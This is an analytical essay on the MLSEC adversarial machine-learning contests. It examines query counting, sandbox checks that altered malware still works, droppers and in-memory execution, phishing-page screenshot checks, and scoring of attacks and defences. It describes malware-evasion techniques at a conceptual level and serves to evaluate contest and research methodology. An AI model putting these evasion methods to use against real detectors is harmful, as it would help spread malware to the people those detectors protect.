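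In the phishing track of the same year, CUJO AI used the other counting method, with each page sent to each model counting as one call. Sending ten pages to seven models therefore counted as 70 calls, and nobody could have got below one call per evasion. By that rule, the malware winner needed 3.1 calls per evasion.

The choice between counting files and counting verdicts matters when comparing years. CUJO AI saw a significant increase in efficiency in 2021 over earlier contests. If the 741 queries of 2020 were also verdicts, and each file went to all three models, the winner that year submitted 247 files for 150 evasions, or 1.6 files per evasion. The 2021 figure is 0.5, so attackers look three times as efficient. Counted in verdicts per evasion, the figure fell from 4.9 to 3.1, which makes them look only about 1.6 times as efficient. Part of the drop in files per evasion comes from the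 number of models, since one file could earn up to six points in 2021 but only three in 2020.

The same ambiguity affects CUJO AI's claim that attackers evaded the best models less than 0.2% of the time in almost 90,000 submissions. Attackers evaded the winning defence 162 times, which is 0.18% of 90,000, so the claim holds only if every submission went to every model. If the 90,000 are verdicts spread evenly over six models, each model judged about 15,000 files, and the rate is 1.1%. Either rate also falls when somebody submits thousands of files that have little chance of evading detection, as the attacker with 55,701 queries seems to have done.

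On CUJO AI's leaderboard for the phishing track, only one of the nine contestants averaged between five and eight queries per evasion, at 6.3, although the company's summary gives that range for most of them. The top two averaged 4.6 and 4.9, which fall in the range only if rounded up. The other six averaged from 3.6 to 36,741.

### Rehearsal that nobody counts

A query count covers only what reaches the organiser's server. *Against All Odds* attributes the low total of 741 queries to local models and knowledge of the field, and the winners' account supports this. SECRET had built its own sandbox and loaded the 2019 contest models into it, so it could test files without querying the server. It guessed that a file which fooled a 2019 model locally would also fool the related model on the server, and it got a reasonable number of evasions on its first attempts. One of the three target classifiers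 was also SECRET's own.

The public release of the EMBER model weakened the hard-label rule, because anyone could run the model locally and read its scores. Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, by the 2020 runner-up, reports that adding a fake Microsoft signature to one file cut its malware score from 0.9999 to 0.3045, and that similar drops were common with the EMBER model. An attacker with only hard labels would have learned that the file passed, but not how much room was left for other changes. The runner-up used 378 queries in total.

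In 2021 Mosquera practised on models trained on EMBER and SOREL, another large public malware dataset, because he reasoned that defenders had few other datasets to choose from. But he had no sandbox, so each time he uploaded a file to see whether it still worked, the defenders' models checked it too. He says this was the main reason he made many unnecessary queries. His lack of a sandbox therefore explains part of the gap between his 3,004 queries and the winner's 600.

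Suppose one attacker tests 10,000 drafts on a surrogate and sends the best 100 to the target, while another sends 10,100 drafts straight to the target. The contest records 100 queries for the first and 10,100 for the second, although both ran 10,100 tests. The first attacker gives the defender about a hundredth as many chances to notice the attack, but the query count is a poor measure of the skill, computing time or work involved. To measure effort, an organiser would have to ask contestants to log their offline tests, and could not verify the logs. Giving everyone the same surrogate and sandbox would reduce the differences between contestants but not remove them, because a defender who also attacks still has a private copy of one target.

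### Should a flagged query cost more?

If queries matter because they may expose the attacker, they shouldn't all count the same. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that a query which the classifier labels as bad is much more expensive than one it accepts. A social network expects users to upload harmless pictures by the hundred, but it may suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. They propose the cost

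cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those labelled as bad, c₀ is the basic price of any query, and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one. MLSEC's tie-break amounts to setting c_flagged to zero. An attack prepared entirely on a surrogate costs nothing by this formula, though it succeeds less often.

In tests of existing hard-label attacks on an image classifier, at least half of all queries were flagged. One attack, RayS, needed a median of only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged.

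To reduce the number of flagged queries, Debenedetti and colleagues borrow from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. If 10,000 small steps separate an accepted input from the malicious one, halving the interval each time finds the boundary between them in about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. Walking from the accepted side one step at a time takes up to 10,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to walk in steps of 100 until the first flag, return to the last accepted point, and continue in single steps, which takes up to 200 queries, two of them flagged. The best method depends on how heavily a flag counts against the attacker, here with c₀ = 1.

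| Search method | Cost if a flag adds 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halving | 14 | 84 | 7,014 | 700,014 |
| Steps of 100, then of 1 | 200 | 220 | 2,200 | 200,200 |
| Single steps | 10,000 | 10,010 | 11,000 | 110,000 |

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Against the commercial image detector, their version of RayS needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the original needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. If each account is allowed seven violations, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25. For attacks that measure the size of a change differently, the stealthy versions reduced flagged queries by a factor of about 1.5 to 7.3 but increased total queries by a factor of 350 to 1,420. Debenedetti and colleagues say those attacks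 are probably impractical.

Salmani and colleagues object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. They count about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones in one of the stealthy attacks. On X (formerly Twitter), 100 flagged posts might use up ten accounts, at ten violations each. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so a million posts would take about 400 accounts in one day, or one account about 400 days. Their own search takes as an input how many unflagged queries count as much as one flagged query. With a ratio of 1,000 and 10,000 steps to search, its first query is 10 steps from the accepted side, whereas halving would start at 5,000. At that ratio, the weighted total of queries is about 2.5 times as high for halving.

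*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) calls the work a promising first step but objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The objection is hard to dispute where a service closes accounts after ten violations. But it counts against the attacks rather than the cost formula, which was meant to expose this weakness.

It is less clear how well the argument fits malware. An attacker who buys an antivirus product can scan drafts on a disconnected computer, where a detection has no consequences. An online scanner that ties each upload to an account is closer to the social network. For MLSEC, the formula would have widened the gaps between attackers. Each evasion takes at least one unflagged verdict, so if the 2021 counts are verdicts, the malware winner had at most 404 flagged queries, the runner-up 2,837 and the third-placed attacker 55,586. At seven flags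 per account, they would have needed up to 58, 406 and 7,941 accounts. The true numbers are lower, because attackers also send harmless files to see how a model reacts.

Nobody outside the contest can work out the exact figures from the published totals. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each. A contest server has to compute every verdict anyway, so an organiser could publish both numbers with almost no extra work.

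### Budgets of ten to forty queries

Recent work on Android malware gives attackers much smaller query budgets than the MLSEC attackers' totals suggest they need. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) allows at most 40 queries per app, each returning a score, and gets most of its successes within ten. Each of the first six queries tests all candidate changes of one kind, such as added permissions or hidden web addresses, to find which kinds lower the score most. In one experiment this cut the candidates from 14,418 to 3,080. The remaining queries go to a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best versions so far.

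With ten queries, the attack evaded detection 96% of the time on average across four detectors on an older set of apps, and 85% of the time across three detectors on a newer set. It evaded the most resistant detector 66% of the time with ten queries and 85% with forty. Scano and colleagues lowered those two figures to 61% and 78% to account for apps that the attack's changes broke. An earlier attack, also limited to forty queries, evaded detection 31% of the time on average on the newer apps, without that adjustment.

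These budgets also exclude offline work. Before its first query, the program tries to build the app with the candidate changes and discards those that make the build fail. Scano and colleagues also tested the program against VirusTotal, a website that runs each upload through about 70 antivirus engines, and used the number of engines that flagged the app as the score. Ten queries cut the average share of engines detecting an app from 27% to 13%. Under the counting rule of MLSEC's phishing track, those ten queries would have counted as about 700.

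A cap on queries would affect some attackers more than others. In the 2021 malware contest, which had 50 files and six models, the winner obtained 600 verdicts, an average of two per file and model. The runner-up obtained 3,004, or about ten per file and model, and the third-placed attacker 55,701, or about 186. A limit of ten would hardly have affected the winner and runner-up, who had practised on their own models.

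## How can organisers tell that an altered sample still works?

An altered file that gets past the classifiers earns nothing if it no longer works. In the malware tracks of MLSEC, the organisers ran altered files in VMRay's sandbox and compared their indicators of compromise (IoCs) with those of the originals.

Suppose one of the 50 files in the 2020 contest is a password stealer. In the sandbox, the original copies itself to a user folder, adds a registry entry so that it starts with Windows, and contacts a server. A contestant adds text from a harmless program to the end of the file and uploads the result, which two of the three models classify as benign. The platform then runs the altered file in the sandbox and looks for the same three traces. The contestant gets two points, one for each model evaded, if all three appear, but none if the registry entry, for example, is missing. According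 to Kaspersky, contestants in 2021 could request verdicts alone or submit a file for the complete test, which included the sandbox run.

The contest platform seems to have checked that altered malware produced all of the original's execution traces, and to have ignored at least some new ones. Mosquera writes that the traces had to be exactly the same. However, when the SECRET team compared the recorded behaviour of an original with that of their altered version, the only difference was an extra process started by the altered version, and the team's files still passed.

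This kind of check can miss damage, because a program may leave every expected trace and then crash before it steals anything. In principle, a contestant could also write a harmless program that creates the same files and contacts the same server. The organisers could not prevent this by keeping the list of traces secret, because contestants had the originals and could run them to see the traces. Nobody appears to have tried it, and it would have been hard to hide, since winners had to publish their methods.

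### Malware that behaves the same way twice

Before the 2020 attack phase, Balazs had to choose the 50 files. According to CUJO AI, all three models had to detect each file, and the file had to produce "static" IoCs in the sandbox, here meaning the same ones on every run. A lot of malware produces different IoCs from run to run, for example because it picks a random name for each file it writes or depends on a server that is sometimes offline.

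Traces that don't appear in every run lead the platform to reject working files. If an original has five IoCs, and each appears in 95% of runs independently of the others, a perfect copy shows all five only 77% of the time. Letting contestants submit the same file three times and counting the best result raises this to 99%, but uses three times as much sandbox time. The organiser can instead run each original several times beforehand and discard any trace that is ever missing. A trace that appears in 80% of runs has a 33% chance of being kept after five runs and an 11% chance after ten.

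Malware that detects sandboxes causes a different problem. Such a program may check how many processors or how much memory the computer has, and stop if it seems to be on an analyst's machine. The original then leaves no traces, so even a completely broken copy would match it perfectly. Requiring each original to show some stable behaviour excludes these files, but it also makes the contest's malware easier to analyse than much of what attackers use, since criminals, unlike contestants, would prefer their files to do nothing in a sandbox.

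The organiser can also make the test machine harder to recognise. Scano and colleagues tested altered Android malware on a real phone instead of an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer), partly because many malicious apps detect emulators. They also used a real phone because some of their apps lacked the code needed to run on the emulator's type of processor and would not install.

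### Working files that failed

One of the 2020 files was a DLL, a library that runs only when another program loads it. The sandbox provided such a program when it ran the original. But the Paraná team had hidden each malware file inside a dropper, so the dropper had to load the DLL instead. At first it tried to start the DLL like an ordinary program, and the submission failed even though the malicious code was intact. According to SECRET, the team had not realised what was wrong and collected some extra failures before changing the dropper to load the DLL through rundll32, a Windows program made for the purpose.

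The 2021 files were more varied. SECRET describes some that start a second copy of themselves from their own file on disk. The team's new method ran the malware in the memory of a harmless program. The file on disk was then the harmless program, so the second copy did nothing malicious. The sandbox was right to reject these altered samples, because the change had removed part of what the malware did.

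Other failures came from differences between machines. SECRET's first attempt at running malware in memory worked on the team's own computers but not in the contest's sandbox, and the team never learned why most of its other submissions failed. The organisers checked some by hand. Kaspersky's malware team tested its files locally because of technical problems with the contest's system, and some of them then failed in the official sandbox. The team finished sixth, and SECRET's unofficial table lists 86 points for that place, so Kaspersky seems to have lost about half of its roughly 180 points in the check. The team was partly responsible, since it had replaced parts of the files' headers and import tables and itself calls several of these changes risky.

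Contestants' tools can break files too. Ceschin and colleagues tried to add sections and imports to the malware with LIEF, a widely used library for reading and editing programs. LIEF worked on their simplest test programs but broke every malware file. MRG Effitas reports that adding sections, which helped William Fleshman win in 2019, made some files useless.

### Five days without a working check

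The platform had been unreliable from the start. MRG Effitas recalls that in 2019 the platform marked valid samples as invalid and invalid ones as valid, and that some contestants believed for days that they had the maximum score. Balazs needed three weeks, about as long as the race lasted, and about sixty code changes before it "more or less" worked. The two organisers took several more days to confirm that Fleshman's solution was valid.

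A more serious error occurred in 2020. The Paraná team uploaded its last files on 6 September and reached the maximum of 150 points. In the final hours of the contest, Ryan Reeves overtook the team on the tie-break. The organisers closed the contest on 19 September, concluded that Reeves had won and congratulated him. They then waited for the write-ups that the rules required from winners.

Balazs was amazed at how simple Reeves's tricks were, and then noticed a bug in the contest platform. For the last five days of the contest, it had accepted every sample as working, even those that crashed. Balazs had introduced the bug himself while fixing a smaller one. CUJO AI corrected the results, which made the Paraná team the winner, and everyone accepted the change.

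At least 106 of Reeves's apparent 150 points must have come from files that did not count. In the final results that Ceschin and colleagues give, the second-placed team has 47 evasions and the third has 44, and Reeves finished no higher than third. The Paraná team's result was unaffected because the team had finished about a week before the bug appeared.

The error could last five days because contestants had no reason to suspect a problem when broken files were accepted. They are more likely to notice when working files are rejected, because they lose points, and several complained about this in 2019. An organiser can catch both kinds of error by sending two control files through the platform every day. The unaltered original should pass, and a copy with a damaged header should fail. In 2020 the damaged copy would have exposed the bug within a day. Rerunning all the leading files before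 announcing a winner would also have exposed it, provided the second run did not use the same faulty comparison. Microsoft had announced that the samples from final submissions would go through the sandbox, but the bug was eventually found because winners had to publish their methods.

### Is a hidden copy still the same sample?

A dropper easily passes the behaviour test because the malware hidden inside it still runs unchanged. After the 2020 contest, SECRET had a tool that could wrap almost any malicious file automatically, so one good wrapper could earn points on all 50 files.

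In 2021 the organisers introduced a rule, quoted in SECRET, that rejected self-extracting archives and droppers "wherein the original malware sample is a payload". The team disliked the rule at first, reasoning that real attackers do whatever is easiest. But it accepted the organisers' argument that once a dropper writes the original malware to disk, an ordinary antivirus program scanning new files would catch it.

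To comply, the team then built a new program that still carried the encoded malware but wrote only one file to disk, a harmless program that displays a greeting. The new program started the harmless one and replaced its contents in memory with the malware. Mosquera, who also used this technique, confirms that the organisers allowed malware to run from memory and would have disqualified only entries that wrote the unmodified malware to disk and ran it. CUJO AI lists extracting hidden payloads in memory among the contestants' methods and does not object to it.

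The rule, read literally, should have excluded the winning entry because its payload was still the original malware. The organisers applied the rule more narrowly, to suit its purpose. An antivirus program that scans new files has a second chance to detect malware if a dropper writes it to disk, but not if it stays in memory.

There is a good argument for allowing droppers. The victim ends up with the same infection, and requiring an "altered" file to have its original bytes rearranged has little to do with how malware authors work. Elastic concedes that real attackers more often change the source code or how they compile it. An author with the source code can build and test a new version without the difficulties that contestants had with compiled files.

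If contestants can use droppers to wrap all 50 files in the same way, the contest tests static classifiers on one wrapper 50 times, and the score is a poor measure of how they handle 50 kinds of malware. Defenders can't flag every file that unpacks and runs a program, because many harmless installers do the same and flagging them would break the limit on false positives. The 2021 rule made attacks harder to automate, because some files stopped working when run from memory. That was the first year in which no contestant got full marks, although the contest also had twice as many models and more kinds of file.

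It is hard to separate droppers from other samples. SECRET found that the organisers' own sample 50 was an installer whose script writes a malicious DLL to disk and loads it, so the original was already a kind of dropper. SECRET's classifier would have missed the team's modified installer but detected the DLL once it was on disk. The team thought this was acceptable in a competition, though not a good imitation of real use.

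The organisers could have followed their own reasoning more closely by having the sandbox collect every file that a sample writes and sending those files to the same classifiers. A model would then count as evaded only if it missed all of them. Droppers would be allowed, but the models would have to miss their contents too. This would require more computing and produce some extra detections of files that the original malware would also have written.

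### Four conditions for a realistic attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, draws distinctions that make the dispute about droppers easier to follow. It lists four things that anyone who designs an attack on real files should state.

*Available transformations* are the changes that the attacker can make. An attacker might be able to add calls to functions that do nothing, but not remove calls that the program needs. MLSEC limited files to 2 MB from 2020 on. The ban on droppers also limited the available transformations, regardless of whether the malware still worked.

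*Preserved semantics* means that the altered file still does what it should. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. They therefore define sameness by a set of tests, Υ. If ⟦z⟧τ stands for what the program z does in the test τ, then the original z and the altered version z′ are equivalent when

⟦z⟧τ = ⟦z′⟧τ for every test τ in Υ.

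A file can therefore be equivalent to its original under one set of tests but not under another. MLSEC in effect used a single test, which ran each altered file in a sandbox and compared its IoCs with the original's. Adding a test can only reduce the number of altered files that pass.

*Plausibility* means the altered object looks genuine to a person who examines it. Pierazzi and colleagues note that this is hard to check automatically and may need human judges. The malware tracks of MLSEC did not require it.

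*Robustness to preprocessing* means that a simple cleaning step would not undo the attack. If A is such a step and T(z) is the altered file, the condition is A(T(z)) = T(z). A file with harmless text added at the end fails this condition if A deletes everything after the last section. The definition is stricter than an attacker needs, since cleaning might change a file and still leave it undetected. MLSEC left preprocessing to the defenders. According to Kaspersky, the organisers suggested that defences cut off a file's last sections before classifying it, which makes any section added there useless.

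Scano and colleagues accept the first two conditions but would not insist on the others. They argue that finding unused code in an app is difficult and error-prone, and they know of no learned malware detector that removes it, although other researchers call this trivial. They also argue that an attacker who wants to get past a classifier does not need to fool an analyst. They add that nobody has tested with human judges whether the supposedly plausible apps look genuine. This is persuasive for a contest between attackers and classifiers, but a company whose analysts inspect suspicious apps would have more reason to care about plausibility.

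### Installing, running and doing the same thing

In June 2026, Scano and colleagues published *DroidBreaker*, which tested older attacks on Android malware detectors at three levels and showed how much the choice of tests matters. The first level checks only that the altered app can be rebuilt and installed, which is as far as several earlier studies went. The second runs the app and looks for crashes in the phone's error log. The third compares the calls that the original and the altered app make to Android's own functions, such as those for storing data or using the network.

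For the two higher levels, they ran each pair of apps for four minutes on a phone, while a program operated the buttons and menus in a fixed order. An altered app passed the third level if it had no fatal error, ran none of the added code meant to stay inactive, and called every monitored function that the original had called. They tested 100 apps per attack at the first level and usually 50 at the others.

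| Attack | Installs | Runs without crashing | Makes the original's calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

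ADE scored perfectly on the first test, but 30 of its 50 apps crashed when run, and another 12 ran without making all the calls that the originals made. One cause was that ADE renamed parts of an app in some places but not others, so the app looked for code under names that no longer existed.

The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues copies pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones and places them where they never run. The original version produced only four installable apps out of 100 against one detector and none against another. A first repair made all 100 installable, but none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues tried to run would start, because the attack had added components that Android refuses to load. After a second repair, all 50 ran. *DroidBreaker* reports in its table that 32 of them (64%) then passed the comparison of calls, but gives 38 (76%) in its text. No other figure in the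 paper shows which is correct.

Somewhat awkwardly, this attack came from the researchers who had defined preserved semantics. They had relied on the attack's construction instead of testing, reasoning that added code should not matter if it never runs. Some of the trouble may be due to the attack's age. Scano and colleagues ran it years later on Android 11, and found that its stability depends heavily on the versions of the Android tools. Their comparison with ADE isn't quite even either, because ADE produced no valid apps from their data, so they tested apps that ADE's developers had released.

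These rates also make the attacks look less successful. With 40 queries, AdvDroidZero evaded a detector called Drebin 84% of the time on the older apps. Scano and colleagues multiply this by the share of apps that still work and get 48%. This assumes that apps that evade detection are no more likely to be broken than the rest, which is doubtful, because more changes probably help with evasion and do more damage. The share of working apps may also be too high. If the 50 test apps had been a random sample of all 100, about 33 should have been installable, but 42 ran without crashing. The 50 were therefore probably drawn from the 66 that installed, which would make the share of all 100 that worked about 37%, not 56%.

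The third level can also give wrong results. In two of DroidBreaker's four failures, the monitoring tool couldn't record all the calls, so those apps may have worked. The other two apps also broke when Scano and colleagues took them apart and rebuilt them without any changes. The check can also pass a broken app, because an app that calls the right functions may still send the data to the wrong address. Scano and colleagues say that operating the apps in a fixed order makes two runs comparable, but they don't report how often two runs of an unaltered app match. Without that figure, it is hard to say how many of AdvDroidZero's 22 failures were real.

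Thorough tests are also slow. Running 50 pairs of apps for four minutes per pair takes more than three hours on one phone. The attackers at MLSEC 2021 submitted at least 15,000 files if the organisers counted each model's verdict separately. One machine would need about 42 days to run that many files for four minutes each. A contest can manage this if attackers get verdicts quickly and send only promising files to the sandbox. The 2021 rules encouraged roughly this by requiring a one-hour wait between sandbox submissions.

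### Pages that must look unchanged

A phishing page works by looking like a real login page, so the organisers of the phishing tracks checked whether an altered page still looked the same as the original. CUJO AI explains that in 2021 the platform opened each altered page in Chrome and took a screenshot. It computed a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel does, and compared it with the hash of the original page. *evasion phishing ai*, an entrant's account of the 2022 track, reports the same rule.

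Comparing screenshot hashes is quick and gives a clear result, but it rejects pages that no victim would find suspicious. Reeves first put the original page inside a frame on a new page, but the platform rejected it because the browser drew it very slightly differently. The Kaspersky phishing team's page looked right once loaded, but its encoding made it so large and slow that it failed the screenshot comparison. A more compact encoding solved the problem.

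Allowing small differences would avoid some of these rejections, but the organiser would have to choose the limit carefully. A screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels has about a million pixels. If 0.1% of them may differ, a contestant can change a square of 32 by 32 pixels, enough to remove a small logo.

The rule is also too lenient because it accepts pages that look identical to the original but no longer collect passwords. Kaspersky's team mentions real phishing pages that consist almost entirely of screenshots. A contestant could have replaced a login form with a picture of it, and a comparison of screenshots would have accepted the page even though nobody could type into the form. To rule this out, the platform would have to enter a made-up password and check that the page tries to send it where the original would.

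In the end, the 2022 face recognition track did not score contestants on whether the altered face still looked like the original. CUJO AI had announced that contestants would receive points if the two looked identical. According to its closing post, the platform calculated the similarity of the two images and showed it to contestants, but only the model's confidence that the image showed the other celebrity counted towards the score. Contestants therefore had no reason to keep the original face recognisable, and the organisers agreed with the winner that a future edition should make more use of the similarity score.

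## How should attacks and defences be scored?

In the malware tracks of MLSEC, an altered file that still worked earned one point for each model it evaded. The maximum score was therefore 150 points with three models and 300 in 2021, when there were six. The maximum in that year's phishing track was 70. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2021 Calls for Researchers and Practitioners* (2021), the defending model that allowed the fewest evasions won.

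The slides by Ceschin and Botacin contain the fullest standings for the attack tracks.

| Place | 2020 (out of 150) | 2021 (out of 300) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Paraná team, 150 | Paraná team, 196 |
| 2 | Embrace The Red, 47 | Mosquera, 167 |
| 3 | 44 | 114 |
| 4 | 1 | 113 |
| 5 | not listed | 97 |
| 6 to 10 | none | 86 (Kaspersky), 74, 68, 13, 12 |

The margin Mosquera gives implies that third place in 2021 scored 115 points, not 114. CUJO AI counts a fifth successful attacker in 2020 who is missing from the slides.

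Contestants often tied for the top score, so the tie-break mattered. The 2019 contest broke ties by finishing time, and the 2020 and 2021 contests by query count. Four phishing contestants reached the maximum score in 2021, so query count alone decided their order. The organisers stopped counting queries in 2022, and CUJO AI reports that the winner of that year's face recognition track used more queries than anyone else. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, the rules of a contest run by the mobile industry's association, breaks ties by success rate and then by the time of the last successful task. Like a query count, a success rate favours people who rehearse offline.

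All-or-nothing scoring ignores how much of the malware still works. After the 2021 contest, SECRET suggested awarding a fraction of a point equal to the share of the original's traces that the altered file reproduces. A password stealer that shows four of its five traces would then earn 0.8 points per model. The team argues that modern malware often works in several steps, and that an infection can still succeed if one is missing. Fractional points would also reduce the effect of traces that vary by chance. But some traces matter more than others. If the missing trace is the connection that sends out the stolen passwords, the file would still earn 0.8 points per model even though the infection would be useless to the attacker.

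### Counts and percentages in 2020

Two sets of results exist for the 2020 defence track. SECRET lists 65 evasions for the Braunschweig team's defence, PEberus, 165 for needforspeed and 270 for the organisers' EMBER model. *Against All Odds* gives 23%, 58% and 94%. These are relative evasion rates, which the Braunschweig team defines as

relative evasion rate of a defence = validated samples that evade it / all validated samples,

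where a validated sample is an altered file that passed the sandbox check.

The counts and percentages agree if there were 286 validated samples, the one total for which 65 rounds to 23%, 165 to 58% and 270 to 94%. The counts can't include the broken files that the platform accepted in the last five days. Ryan Reeves's apparent full marks would have added 50 evasions to each defence's count, and PEberus had already conceded 50 to the Paraná team, so its count would have been 100 instead of 65.

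The 286 validated samples include only files that evaded at least one of the three models, because the platform sent only those files to the sandbox. Files that all three models caught therefore never counted in any defence's favour. If the contest had included only one defence, every validated sample would have evaded it, and its relative evasion rate would have been 100% however good it was.

A defence's evasion rate therefore depends on which other defences are in the contest, and adding a weak one makes the others look better. All but 16 of the 286 samples evaded the EMBER model. Without that model, only samples that evaded PEberus or needforspeed would have reached the sandbox. There were at least 165 of these, if every sample that evaded PEberus also evaded needforspeed, and at most 230, if none did. PEberus would still have had 65 evasions, but its rate would have been between 28%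 and 39%.

The relative rates still rank defences fairly if they faced the same samples, but they don't measure how often an attempt succeeded. CUJO AI counted 5,654 checks by the three models, or about 1,885 files if every file went to all three. PEberus let through 65 of those, or 3.4%. That figure makes PEberus look better than it was, because the 1,885 include files that no longer worked.

Attackers get a point only once for each file and model, but a defence's evasion count seems to rise with every working version of the same file. In the 2020 standings, the attackers' scores add up to 242, while the defences conceded 500 evasions. The EMBER model conceded 270, although five successful attackers with 50 files each could have evaded it at most 250 times if each file counted once. The gap was much wider in 2021, with 940 points for attackers and 3,874 evasions. An attacker who has got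 a file past a weak model and keeps altering it to get past a strong one may add another evasion to the weak model's count each time.

### The best defence of 2021: 0.2%, 4% or 64%?

CUJO AI announced that attackers had evaded the best models of 2021 less than 0.2% of the time. SECRET, whose model won, reports its own evasion rate as 4.18%. Both rates are based on the same 162 evasions.

SECRET divided 162 by 3,874, the total for all six defences. This gives the model's share of all evasions, which differs from a relative evasion rate because a sample that evades six models counts six times in the total. SECRET's method would have given PEberus 13% in 2020 instead of 23%. The published results do not include the number of validated samples in 2021, but it must lie between 1,840, the count for the weakest defence, and 3,874, the number if no sample evaded more than one model. These bounds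 give a range for each defence's relative evasion rate.

| Year | Defence | Entrant | Evasions | Relative evasion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | PEberus | Braunschweig team | 65 | 23% |
| 2020 | needforspeed | Paraná team | 165 | 58% |
| 2020 | ember | Organisers | 270 | 94% |
| 2021 | secret | Paraná team | 162 | 4.2% to 8.8% |
| 2021 | A1 | Mosquera | 193 | 5.0% to 10.5% |
| 2021 | kipple | Another contestant | 231 | 6.0% to 12.6% |
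| 2021 | scanner_only_v1 | Another contestant | 714 | 18.4% to 38.8% |
| 2021 | model2_thresh_90 | Another contestant | 734 | 18.9% to 39.9% |
| 2021 | submission 3 | Another contestant | 1,840 | 47.5% to 100% |

The 2021 contest included a very weak model that let in many samples, and these samples lowered the rate of every other defence. The lower rates in 2021 are therefore not evidence that defences had improved since 2020.

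The organisers' 0.2% has a different denominator, "almost 90,000" submissions. The queries of the ten attackers in the slides add up to 86,860, which is presumably the source of that number. The winning defence's 162 evasions are 0.19% of it, but the runner-up's 193 are 0.22%, so only one model was below 0.2%. (If the queries were verdicts from single models, the winner's rate is 1.1%.)

The attacker who finished third made 55,701 of the 86,860 queries. If none of the 162 evasions were this person's, the evasion rate per query would have been 0.52% without those queries instead of 0.19%, although the model and the successful attacks would have been the same. Anybody could also lower the rate by uploading unaltered malware, and 86,860 such files would halve it from 0.19% to about 0.09%.

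CUJO AI reports that the top contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past all six models. Getting 25 files past all six earns 150 points, and getting 32 past them earns 192. Only the Paraná team scored at least 192, and Mosquera was the only other contestant with at least 150. So the Paraná team evaded the best defence with at least 64% of the files, and Mosquera did so with at least half. An attacker who prepares well and submits only promising files faces odds much closer to these than to 0.2%.

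### Other ways to score a defence

An organiser could score a defence by its worst result against any single attacker. If n(a, d) is the number of original files for which attacker a produced a working version that evades defence d, the score is the largest n(a, d) divided by 50. Repeated versions and hopeless submissions don't affect it. It also suits defenders in practice, who have to worry about the most capable attacker even if the others fail. But it may not separate the defences. In 2020 the Paraná team evaded all three defences with all 50 files, so PEberus and the EMBER model would have tied at 100%, although the other attackers had far more trouble with PEberus.

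The combined share, meaning the share of original files that at least one attacker got past the defence, is at least as high as the worst case, meaning the highest share by any single attacker, and can be much higher. If five attackers each get a different ten of 50 files past a defence, the worst case is 20% but the combined share is 100%. The combined share is the better measure if attackers share their methods. However, adding attackers can raise it but never lower it, so it is a poor basis for comparing a contest with five successful attackers to one with ten.

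Here is how the two winning defences look under each measure.

| Measure | PEberus, 2020 | secret, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasions | 65 | 162 |
| Share of all evasions | 13% | 4.2% |
| Relative evasion rate | 23% | 4.2% to 8.8% |
| Evasions per file submitted | about 3.4% | 0.19% or 1.1% |
| Files evaded by the most successful attacker | 100% | at least 64% |

If attackers eventually evade every defence, the organiser could still compare defences by the number of queries made before the first evasion. The comparison would have to include attackers who never succeed. Suppose three attackers need 40, 200 and 900 queries, and two more give up after 3,000 and 5,000. The median is 900, but leaving out the two who gave up would lower it to 200. Attackers who practise on a surrogate classifier would need very few queries to evade any defence that resembles it, so this measure also partly reflects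 how unusual a defence is.

Time is easier to record than attackers' offline effort. A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, offered a 20% bonus to the first team to break each defence (*Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information*). The bonus gave attackers a reason to try unbroken defences. It also made the start time important, and the organisers moved the start by a day so they could watch the first few hours in case something went wrong.

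None of these measures takes false positives into account. Kaspersky's team tried ordinary programs such as Notepad, Paint and 7-Zip on the 2021 models, and Kaspersky reports that the winning defence flagged most of the clean files it received. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold to give the same FPR on the same varied benign files, then compare TPRs on the attack samples. On validated samples, the TPR is 100% minus the relative evasion rate, so PEberus had 77%, needforspeed 42% and the EMBER model 6%. However, the models' makers chose these thresholds, and the FPRs may have differed.

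The organiser would have to set the thresholds before the attack. With a threshold of 0.8, attackers under hard-label access may stop as soon as a file passes, perhaps with a score of 0.79. If the organiser later lowers the threshold to 0.75, the model catches that file, though the attacker might easily have lowered its score further. Some defences, such as Mosquera's six-layer one, also have no single threshold to adjust.

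### Few attackers, easy targets and small prizes

SECRET reasonably doubted how representative the 2020 defence ranking was, since it depended on the attackers' abilities. The Paraná team alone accounts for at least 50 of the 65 evasions of PEberus. Without that team, PEberus would have been evaded at most 15 times, and readers might have concluded that it was close to unbeatable. *Against All Odds* reports that adding signatures, the runner-up's method, succeeded against PEberus only 18% of the time.

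PEberus won by 100 evasions, which would probably have been enough against a different set of attackers too. The 2021 margin of 31 is less secure. One attacker can alter all 50 files with one method, so a method that worked on the winner but not the runner-up could have reversed their order. Repeated versions weaken the margin further, because a contestant who uploaded five working versions of seven files would add 35 evasions. Some of the evasions counted against the winner came from its frozen software, and without that fault the margin would have been larger.

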